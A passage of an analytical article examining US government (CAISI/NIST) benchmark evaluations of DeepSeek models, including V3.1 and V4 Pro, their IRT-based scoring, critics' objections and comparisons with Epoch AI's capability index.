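He was right that DeepSeek was "far behind" in cybersecurity, but the phrase is too strong for most of the other tests and wrong for MMLU-Pro. American models as a group did not dominate either. V3.1 outscored Opus 4, Anthropic's flagship of that May, on three of the eight reprinted tests, including OTIS-AIME by nearly 11 points. It outscored gpt-oss on six of the eight and trailed it only in cybersecurity. V3.1 was also the best open-weight model in the table for software repair.

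CAISI was more careful than the secretary. It cautioned that including models in the report does not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general," according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. That is partly standard language for an agency that avoids endorsing products, but CAISI also called the results preliminary and said its measurements were "known to have methodological limitations."

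Some of the coverage exaggerated further. Tom's Hardware reported that American models generally outperformed DeepSeek's by 20% to 80%, but that range applied only to software and cyber tasks. On MMLU-Pro, the best American model answered just over 1% more questions correctly than V3.1. Tom's Hardware also wrote that American models won every test, whereas NIST claimed only "almost every benchmark."

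### Objections to the evaluation

The harshest published criticism is *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (Hartford, 2025), which calls the report "a political hit piece disguised as science." Hartford makes uncensored versions of open models and acknowledged that he had a stake in the argument. He mainly objected to the report's choice of models, its private benchmarks and its politics.

Hartford objected that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama or those of the French company Mistral, though CAISI did test gpt-oss, which is open. Testing more open models would have helped to show whether DeepSeek's security problems were unusual, because open models tend to have fewer safeguards. DeepSeek would probably also have looked more capable in that comparison. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, the best Chinese open models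 overtook the best American ones in late 2024 and have led since, both in Arena's ratings and on Artificial Analysis's index. But CAISI had to compare DeepSeek with frontier models to find out how far it trailed them, and those models were closed.

Hartford also dismissed CAISI's private benchmarks as "secret" because nobody outside can reproduce the results. This is a real drawback of held-out tests, but the main finding doesn't depend on them. Cybench and SWE-Bench Verified are public, so outsiders can check V3.1's scores on both. Hartford acknowledged that DeepSeek's models "perform slightly worse on certain benchmarks," but this understates a gap of 33.5 points about as much as Lutnick overstated the other gaps.

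Tom's Hardware pointed out that DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, in the same week as the report, "possibly rendering some of these tests moot." CAISI could hardly have included it, because a 69-page evaluation takes weeks, and even V3.1 was less than six weeks old when the report appeared. DeepSeek presented V3.2-Exp as an experiment in cutting running costs and reported about the same performance as before, so including it would have changed the scores very little. The omission would matter more for the cost comparison. Anthropic also released a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same day as V3.2-Exp.

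The complaint about politics is fair when applied to the evaluation's presentation. The White House had ordered the evaluation as part of its AI Action Plan, and Lutnick introduced it as a test of "American vs. adversary AI." Hartford argued that its purpose was to protect American companies by discouraging people from using Chinese models. The political framing may well have influenced what CAISI chose to test and which results NIST put at the top of its summary. It seems less likely to have produced the scores themselves, since several are favorable to DeepSeek. Hartford also spent much of his essay rebutting the idea that the models contain spyware or hidden back doors, which NIST's summary does not claim.

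### Kimi K2 Thinking

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on November 6. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, so DeepSeek no longer led Chinese developers.

However, CAISI called the new model "only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1," which had come out eleven weeks earlier.

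| Benchmark (%) | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| MMMLU | 82.2 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| GPQA | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |

Kimi K2 Thinking's average gain over V3.1 was a little over 4 points, so "modest" is a fair description, but the gains were uneven. It improved on V3.1 by almost 14 points on CVE-Bench and by about 7 on each of the mathematics tests, and it beat GPT-5 on SMT 2025. It did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, and it scored lower than Opus 4, which was then five and a half months old, on CVE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified.

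## How did the US government arrive at eight months for V4?

CAISI published its evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, a week after DeepSeek released the preview. According to NIST, V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, but performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a shorter lag. CAISI judged that the scores in DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), made the model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, both then about two months old. Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek itself claimed less, putting its lag at three to six months.

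CAISI converted test results into months by giving each model a single ability score, plotting the scores by release date, and looking at how far apart in time the two countries' models were.

### From test results to a single score

CAISI's chart covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks, but V4 Pro was tested on only nine of them. Some of the others were older tests. Because the models were tested on different sets of benchmarks, CAISI could not simply average each model's scores. A teacher comparing students who sat different exams has the same problem. If the exams have enough questions in common, the teacher can use those questions to work out which exam was harder and adjust the marks.

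Item Response Theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, does this statistically. CAISI used its simplest version, in which each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

P = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the successes and failures CAISI recorded.

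In the fit, CAISI weighted five domains equally: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. Without these weights, SWE-Bench Verified, which has 489 tasks, would have counted 16 times as much as OTIS-AIME, which has 30.

This version of IRT has one parameter per task, its difficulty. A common alternative adds a second parameter for how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. CAISI preferred the simpler version partly for its "strong predictive performance." In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argued generally for explicit statistical models in AI testing, partly because such models can estimate each question's difficulty.

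Finally, CAISI converted ability to an Elo-style scale like Arena's, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. In symbols,

score = C + (400 / ln 10) × θ ≈ C + 174θ

where C is an arbitrary constant. A score of 800 therefore means nothing by itself, and only the differences between models matter.

| Model | Score, with 95% margin | Difference from V4 Pro | Odds of solving a task, relative to V4 Pro |
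|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | +460 | 14 times |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | +199 | 3.1 times |
| V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | | |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | −51 | 0.75 times |

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have a 61% chance. V4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini is small enough that chance could just barely explain it.

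GPT-5.5's estimated odds of solving a task are 14 times V4 Pro's, a bigger gap than their test scores suggest. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a hacking test where the gap was widest in percentage points, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro 32%, which is only about five times the odds. The two figures differ mostly because test scores average over easy and hard tasks. Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks on which V4 Pro's chance of success is 90%, 50% and 10%. V4 Pro should score 50% overall. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 should score about 85%, which is only five and a half times the odds overall. The 14 applies to a single task of a given difficulty and doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is 14 times as good.

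### From a score to months

CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date and drew one straight line through the American frontier models and another through the Chinese ones. In its version of this chart, CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) counts a model as frontier if its ability is higher than that of every earlier model from the same country, and starts the lines with OpenAI's o1. On such a chart, the lag is the horizontal distance from a Chinese model back to American models at the same height.

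NIST said that V4 Pro was level with GPT-5 and that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months." GPT-5 was actually eight and a half months old when DeepSeek released V4 Pro.

The scores also give a rough idea of how precise the estimate is. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in eight and a half months, or about 54 a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin equals about two weeks of progress. Progress was slower at first, since Opus 4.6 scored only about 200 points higher than GPT-5 in February 2026, six months after GPT-5. At that slower rate, the margin equals a little under a month.

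Chance in V4 Pro's results therefore can't explain the difference between eight months and two. V4 Pro would have needed about 200 more points to match Opus 4.6, or three times the odds of success on every task. But the margin of error covers only chance within a given set of tests, and a different set could move the score much further.

### Where V4 Pro fell behind

The table gives all nine results, with each model at its highest or near-highest reasoning setting. The weights are calculated as if CAISI had used only these nine tests. GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 result because its run had technical problems.

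| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | V4 Pro's gap to GPT-5.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) | 39 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 10% | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 7 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 10% | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | 34 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research science) | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | 5 |
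| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 10% | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 20% | 79% | 63% | – | 46% | 33 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% | 0 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | 3 |

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and by 7 points or less on every other benchmark. It beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests.

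The three tests with wide gaps carry half the weight, mainly because ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond are each the only test in their domain. A weighted average of the scores shows how much the result depends on these three tests. It is cruder than CAISI's fit, but anyone can recalculate it from the table.

| Tests left out | V4 Pro's average gap to GPT-5.5 (points) | V4 Pro's average gap to Opus 4.6 (points) |
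|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 7.7 |
| PortBench | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 16.8 | 5.3 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 15.3 | 6.1 |
| PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 13.4 | 4.0 |
| All three | 4.8 | 0.6 |

Removing any one of the three tests leaves most of the gap, but removing all three puts V4 Pro almost level with Opus 4.6, roughly where DeepSeek's own results put it. Whether the gap is two months or eight therefore depends mostly on how much weight these three tests deserve.

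There is a good case for letting the three hard tests strongly influence the result, because the other six could hardly separate the models by 2026. Averaged across those six, GPT-5.5 scored 92%, V4 Pro 88%, Opus 4.6 87% and GPT-5.4 mini 85%. IRT partly accounts for this. In the version CAISI used, the information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of succeeding at the task. That product is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and only 0.04 when it is 96%. The three hard tests would therefore have strongly influenced V4 Pro's score even without the domain weights.

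The argument against this method is that a single ability score poorly describes a model with uneven abilities. The method assumes that a more able model has better odds of success on every task, by the same factor. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 in science and mathematics but fell far behind it elsewhere, so its score of 800 falls between two quite different levels of ability.

The match with GPT-5 is also a compromise. In 2025, CAISI tested GPT-5 on four of the same benchmarks, and V4 Pro beat those scores on all four.

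| Benchmark (%) | GPT-5, as CAISI tested it in 2025 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0 | 73.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 86.9 | 90.4 |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 95.7 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 97.1 |

CAISI may have changed its setup between the two evaluations, which makes the 10-point difference in software repair particularly uncertain. But if the scores are comparable, V4 Pro was less than eight months behind on these tests. It presumably did worse than GPT-5 on some of the newer, harder tests, where it would be more than eight months behind.

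### Tests that outsiders cannot run

Hartford's 2025 objection to CAISI's private benchmarks applies to one of the nine tests, PortBench. CAISI built it and keeps it private, so nobody else can check V4 Pro's 44% score. But excluding PortBench reduces V4 Pro's average gap to GPT-5.5 only from 20 points to about 17.

ARC-AGI-2 belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, which is independent of the government. CAISI used the "semi-private" set of puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen. The foundation also tests models itself, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores for DeepSeek's models alongside American ones. CAISI averages the scores differently from the foundation, so their figures don't match exactly, but CAISI scored every model in its table the same way.

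CAISI calls CTF-Archive-Diamond a public benchmark and describes it as 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed. In these challenges, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Some commentators have wrongly assumed that this benchmark is private too, perhaps because CAISI chose the challenges.

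V4 Pro did badly on the two held-out tests, which together make up 30% of the weight, but its widest gap was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. The American models had the most room to pull ahead on these three tests, so difficulty explains the pattern at least as well as DeepSeek tuning its model to public tests or contamination inflating its scores on them. The software results do fit tuning or contamination, since V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 34 behind on the private one.

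To preempt suspicion of bias, CAISI said that it had committed to the whole set of benchmarks in advance and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results." That rules out the worst kind of cherry-picking, in which a tester runs many benchmarks and keeps the unflattering ones. It doesn't settle whether the set was fair, or whether abstract puzzles should count as much as all of software engineering.

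One of NIST's charts shows only part of CAISI's evaluation. It compares the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, on which V4 Pro is about level with the American models, with CAISI tests on which V4 Pro lags. The chart omits CAISI's mathematics results, which were good for DeepSeek and would have made the contrast less stark.

CAISI also promised a fuller account of its method and a detailed description of PortBench. The July report on GLM-5.2 has a one-page appendix on the method and a short paragraph on PortBench, and as of December 2026 NIST listed no separate publication on either. According to that paragraph, PortBench gives partial credit for the share of hidden checks that a rewritten program passes, so V4 Pro's score of 44% doesn't mean that it successfully rewrote 44% of the programs. It remains unclear how CAISI fitted partial credit into a method built on right and wrong answers.

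V4 Pro's PortBench score is also less precise than the others. The July report gives it a standard error of 5.4 points, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5.5. But the 34-point gap between them is nearly six times their combined standard error, so chance can't explain it.

### The estimated cyber score

V4 Pro attempted only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges. CAISI used item response theory (IRT) to estimate its score on the full set as 32%, and marked the figure with a footnote. CAISI didn't publish how many challenges V4 Pro attempted or why it didn't run the rest.

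Such an estimate is reasonable in principle. Other models' results show how hard each challenge is. The formula combines that difficulty with V4 Pro's ability to calculate its chance of solving each challenge it did not attempt, and the average of those chances fills in the missing part of the score. The estimate will be poor if V4 Pro's hacking ability differs from the ability value CAISI used in the formula. If CAISI used the value it had calculated from all five domains, V4 Pro's strong mathematics results would have raised its cyber score.

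The 32% estimate probably had little effect on the 800. IRT can work with missing results, so the fit needed only the challenges V4 Pro had attempted, and CAISI would have calculated the 32% afterwards. Even a large error in the estimate wouldn't change the overall picture much. If V4 Pro had scored 46%, as Opus 4.6 did, its weighted average gap to GPT-5.5 would fall from 20 points to about 17, and it would still be about 5 points behind Opus 4.6.

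The missing runs do make it hard to judge V4 Pro's lag in cybersecurity specifically. In July CAISI was still using the estimate without a margin of error, although it gave one for every other score in the table. It was more open about a similar problem that month. Its joint report with the British government's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), warned that the cyber rating of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had an unusually wide margin because it came from a single benchmark.

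In its July report, CAISI says it tested a version of GPT-5.5 without the outer layer of safeguards that the public version has, so that the model would refuse fewer tasks. GPT-5.5's scores in that report match the May scores to the nearest point, so CAISI probably used the same runs in both. Removing the safeguards is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but an ordinary customer who gave GPT-5.5 the same hacking challenges might get more refusals, and so a lower score than 71%.

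### The software around the model

Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert, who write about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, published the most detailed outside assessment of the evaluation two weeks after it appeared. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (2026), they traced V4 Pro's low rating to the same three tests and objected to how CAISI ran the tests that require a model to work as an agent.

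CAISI gave every model the same basic harness (the software that connects an agent to the computer it works on) and a fixed token budget for each task. Brand and Lambert point out that developers train their models to work in richer harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or the open-source OpenCode. They would rather see each model tested in the harness that suits it best, with prompts written for it.

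Their example is less convincing. They write that setups like CAISI's make rewriting an application in another language appear impossible on benchmarks, although developers had recently moved Bun, a large programming tool, from one language to another with a million changed lines of code. But GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench in the basic harness, so CAISI's results suggest that the task is possible and that V4 Pro was much worse at it than GPT-5.5.

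A better harness also might not favour DeepSeek. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, and the American models might gain as much from their preferred software as V4 Pro would. CAISI kept the harness and budgets the same to make the results comparable. That is the right choice for comparing models under equal conditions, but Brand and Lambert's approach would be better for finding out what a customer could get from each.

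The token budget may matter more. CAISI allowed a million "weighted" tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. Tokens a model writes count in full towards the budget, while tokens it reads count for much less. CAISI ran V4 Pro at its maximum thinking level, as DeepSeek recommends, and a model that reasons at length could use up its budget before it finishes a task. CAISI didn't report how often this happened.

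To check its setup, CAISI ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation is unlikely. But GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, so this check did not cover the harness or the budgets, which affect only the agent tests.

Brand, who wrote most of the passage, and Lambert agree that the benchmarks are imperfect, but Brand thinks the closed models have a smaller lead over the best open ones than Lambert does. Their newsletter also said that V4 Pro "seems to underdeliver relative to its size" and called the smaller V4 Flash "the real star of the show."

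### Was the gap widening?

In its text, NIST says only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, which if anything suggests a steady lag. But many readers also concluded from CAISI's chart that China was falling further behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that, according to CAISI, the gap "keeps widening", and Brand and Lambert described the result in much the same way.

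The idea of a widening gap comes from the two fitted lines, which move apart. On a chart with straight lines, that implies a growing lag as well as a growing score gap. If the American line rises by b points a month and the Chinese line by c, the lag grows each month by

1 − c/b

months. If the Chinese line were 10% less steep, for instance, the lag would grow by a tenth of a month every month, or a little over a month a year.

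However, the slopes are much less certain than the scores. CAISI fitted the Chinese line to the few models that had set a new Chinese record in the 15 months since R1. With so few points, the first and last strongly influence the slope. The American line ended with GPT-5.5, which was brand new and 261 points above Opus 4.6. NIST's description of the May chart mentions margins of error for the models but not for the lines. CAISI added margins for the lines in July, as a shaded band containing the straight lines that plausibly fit the data.

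A change of tests could also have widened the gap between the lines. Chinese models do best on the older public benchmarks and worst on tests such as PortBench. If CAISI rated the models of early 2025 mainly on the older benchmarks and those of 2026 mainly on the newer ones, the Chinese models would seem to fall further behind even if the real gap had stayed the same. NIST didn't publish which of the 35 models took which tests, so outsiders can't rule this out.

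The Decoder and Brand and Lambert both pointed to independent indexes that showed no steady widening. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggested that the gap might be growing because American companies were using AI to speed up work on their next models, a reason that doesn't depend on CAISI's lines. It noted how much GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both announced that April, had improved on their predecessors. By August, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) instead asked why American companies, despite having far more resources, "can't seem to pull away in capabilities."

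## What do independent trackers show from R1 to V4?

CAISI has evaluated DeepSeek's models in detail twice, and only the second evaluation estimated their lag behind US frontier models. Several groups outside the government score most notable models soon after release, so their results can show how DeepSeek's position changed between R1 in January 2025 and V4 Pro in April 2026. The relevant groups here are Epoch AI, METR, Artificial Analysis and Arena.

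Many of the independent trackers' best-known figures describe either the best Chinese model, whichever company made it, or the best open-weight model, which has sometimes been American. These figures describe DeepSeek only when it leads the category. It has led both at times, but it led neither when it released V4 Pro.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as a single scale of general capability that combines 41 benchmarks. The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Developers may report only favorable results, but Epoch AI's guide to the scores, *Epoch Capabilities Index*, argues that the other two sources limit this bias because they publish results whatever the outcome.

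Like CAISI, Epoch AI uses item response theory, but it works with a model's overall score on each benchmark instead of with single tasks. It gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A model with capability C should then score

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope controls how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a steep slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of only 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but only within a narrow range of ability.

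Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. This gives a range of plausible values for each model, and the published ECI is the average of that range. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are little help in estimating ability.

The raw numbers have no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes two models on the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is always 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, is always 150. Every other model's place follows from those two:

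ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

A score of 150 therefore means only "as good as GPT-5". V4 Pro has an ECI of 149.2 and GPT-5.5 has 158.7. With those values, the first formula gives expected scores on ARC-AGI of 69% for V4 Pro and 94% for GPT-5.5. On WeirdML, it gives 58% and 74%.

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which stresses that the method makes no assumption about how capabilities grow over time. This is important for measuring a lag because a method that assumed steady progress would partly produce the trend it was meant to find. Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models are on the scale, funded the paper, and some of its safety researchers worked on it. The index belongs to Epoch AI.

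### DeepSeek's scores on the index

The table gives the ECI of each main DeepSeek release, mostly from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026. The lag is the time between the release of a DeepSeek model and the release of the newest American model it matched, counting only American models that set a new record when they came out. A DeepSeek model matched an American one if it scored higher, or no more than one point lower.

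| DeepSeek model | ECI | 90% interval | US model matched (ECI) | Lag (months) | Points behind the best US model at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 6.2 | 9.6 |
| R1 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 | o1-mini (136.6) | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| R1-0528 | 142.0 | 140.0–143.4 | o1 (142.7) | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| V3.1 (older data) | 138.5 | 135.1–143.0 | o1-mini (136.4) | 11.3 | 11.5 |
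| V3.2-Exp | 145.0 | 142.5–146.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| V3.2 | 146.5 | 144.8–147.7 | o3 (147.1) | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| V4 Pro | 149.2 | 147.5–151.2 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 8.6 | 12.5 |

V4 Pro is level with GPT-5 on Epoch AI's ECI, as it was in CAISI's evaluation. This is good evidence that the government's figure of about eight months wasn't an artefact of its choice of tests, because Epoch AI is outside the government, used more benchmarks and fitted them with a different version of the method. The two results aren't fully independent, since both include puzzles from the ARC family, and they differ on some other models. CAISI put V4 Pro a little above GPT-5.4 mini, while the ECI puts the two almost exactly level.

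The estimated lag is sensitive to the one-point margin used to define a match. GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released in October 2025, scored 150.3, which is 1.05 points above V4 Pro and just outside that margin. With a slightly wider margin, V4 Pro would match GPT-5 Pro and its lag would fall to six and a half months.

A trend line gives a longer lag. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024. That line passed V4 Pro's score in mid-July 2025, a little over nine months before DeepSeek released the model. V4 Pro's 90% interval is almost 4 points wide, or about three months of progress at that rate. The ECI therefore supports a lag of roughly six to ten months for V4 Pro. A two-month lag is very hard to reconcile with the index, because the best American models of February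 and March 2026 scored between 155 and 159.

R1's lag is harder to determine because its score is almost exactly halfway between those of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview, and the full o1. The rule in the table gives a lag of just over four months. Matching R1 to the model with the nearest score would give about one month, because R1 is a tenth of a point closer to o1 than to o1-mini. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's own scores gave nearly the same two lags in January 2025.

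### Did DeepSeek fall further behind after R1?

Leaving out V3.1, DeepSeek's lag on this index grew with every release after R1, from about four months to more than eight. The score gap rose from 3 points to more than 12. Part of the last increase is due to timing, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, the most expensive version of its new model, one day before V4 Pro. But V4 Pro was also 9.4 points behind the ordinary GPT-5.5, three times R1's gap.

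Between R1 and V4 Pro, DeepSeek gained 9.5 points in 15 months, or between 7 and 8 points a year, while the American frontier gained about 14 a year. This comparison is unfavorable to DeepSeek because it starts from R1, the company's high point. R1 came out only 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher, mostly because DeepSeek added reasoning to the same base model. Measured from V3 instead, DeepSeek gained about 12 points a year, close to the frontier's pace, and its lag grew only from 6.2 to 8.6 months.

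So R1 was unusually close to the frontier, and DeepSeek then drifted back towards its earlier position. Something similar happened to many of its rivals. OpenAI had found a quick way to improve models by training them to reason, DeepSeek copied it within months, and later improvements took more work. The ECI alone can't show whether a shortage of chips, a change of priorities or bad luck slowed DeepSeek.

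V3.1 looks much worse than the models before and after it, but its score is probably wrong. Epoch AI gave it 138.5 in an older edition of the data, below even the January R1, yet V3.1 beat that R1 on seven of eight benchmarks in CAISI's tests. The interval for V3.1's score is nearly 8 points wide. The older edition also lists runs with and without "thinking" under the same model, so results from the quicker mode may have lowered the score. The September 2026 edition gives no score for V3.1.

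Other scores have moved too, because Epoch AI refits the whole scale whenever it adds results. V3.2 rose from 144.6 in the older edition to 146.5 now, equivalent to more than a month and a half of frontier progress, although the model itself had not changed. When Epoch AI published the older data, it wrote that no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3. V3.2 is still below o3, but now within a point of it.

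A single index can also hide a weakness on the hardest problems. On Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, V3.2 solved only one problem, or about 2%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier, solved about 19%. A single problem is a poor basis for estimating the lag in months, but the result does show that DeepSeek's strength in school and university competitions did not carry over to research-level mathematics.

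### The best Chinese model

According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023. Over that period, the best Chinese model trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The analysis used data up to December 2025, so it covers R1 and V3.2 but not V4 Pro.

Epoch AI calculated the average by taking the best Chinese model available on each day and working out how long it had been since the leading American model was no better. It treated scores within one point as equal. The average covers every day, including the long waits between Chinese releases, so the lag could have been shorter than the seven-month average on the days when Chinese companies released their best models.

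The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when DeepSeek's V2 became the first Chinese model to catch up with GPT-4. METR considered V2 still worse than GPT-4 on most benchmarks, but the two views are close, because V2 scored 125 on the index and GPT-4 126, which Epoch AI counts as a tie.

DeepSeek has not always been the Chinese company closest to the frontier. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, V3 and both versions of R1 were the best Chinese models when they came out. Alibaba took the lead in July 2025 with a version of its Qwen3 model. DeepSeek regained it by 0.2 points with V3.2-Exp, lost it to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and took it back by 0.4 points with V3.2. Both margins are far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the three companies were effectively tied for most of that autumn.

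By April 2026 DeepSeek was no longer first even nominally. V4 Pro's 149.2 put it below four Chinese models that had come out in the previous month:

| Chinese model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 149.4–152.6 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 | 149.3–152.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 31 March 2026 | 149.4 | 147.5–151.4 |
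| Qwen 3.6 Max, preview (Alibaba) | 20 April 2026 | 149.3 | 147.9–152.2 |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | 147.5–151.2 |

All five intervals overlap, so the order could easily be wrong. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and the ECI doesn't clearly contradict that. But by the rule used for DeepSeek's models, Kimi K2.6 matched GPT-5 Pro and was about six and a half months behind when it came out, two months less than V4 Pro's lag. Treating V4 Pro's lag as China's would therefore have slightly overstated how far behind China was.

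### The best open-weight model

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In a later analysis covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, it put the average at four months.

Open-weight models trailed by three or four months and Chinese models by seven, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason for the difference is that the open-weight figure includes American models. Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, and Epoch AI rated it on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. That closed the gap between open and closed models until OpenAI released o1-mini in September, but it didn't reduce the Chinese lag because Llama is American.

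The other reason is that the 2026 figure rests on a more generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI used bootstrapping, repeatedly redrawing its benchmark scores at random and refitting the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these trials. An open model could therefore count as caught up despite a lower score, if chance might explain the difference. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

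The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because the later figure is within the margin of error of the earlier one and the two analyses cover very different periods. The average gap was 7 points in the first analysis and 8 in the second, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The four-month figure for 2026 mainly measures the lag of Moonshot AI and Z.ai, so it would be a mistake to use it as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's V3.2 was the best open-weight model only until 27 January, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, and Chinese rivals held that position for the rest of the period. V4 Pro did not yet have an ECI score when Epoch AI did the analysis.

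Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public tests. This problem affects any index that relies heavily on public benchmarks, and CAISI's software engineering results for V4 Pro fit the same pattern. Epoch's comparison also leaves out the American companies' unreleased models.

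### METR's tests after R1

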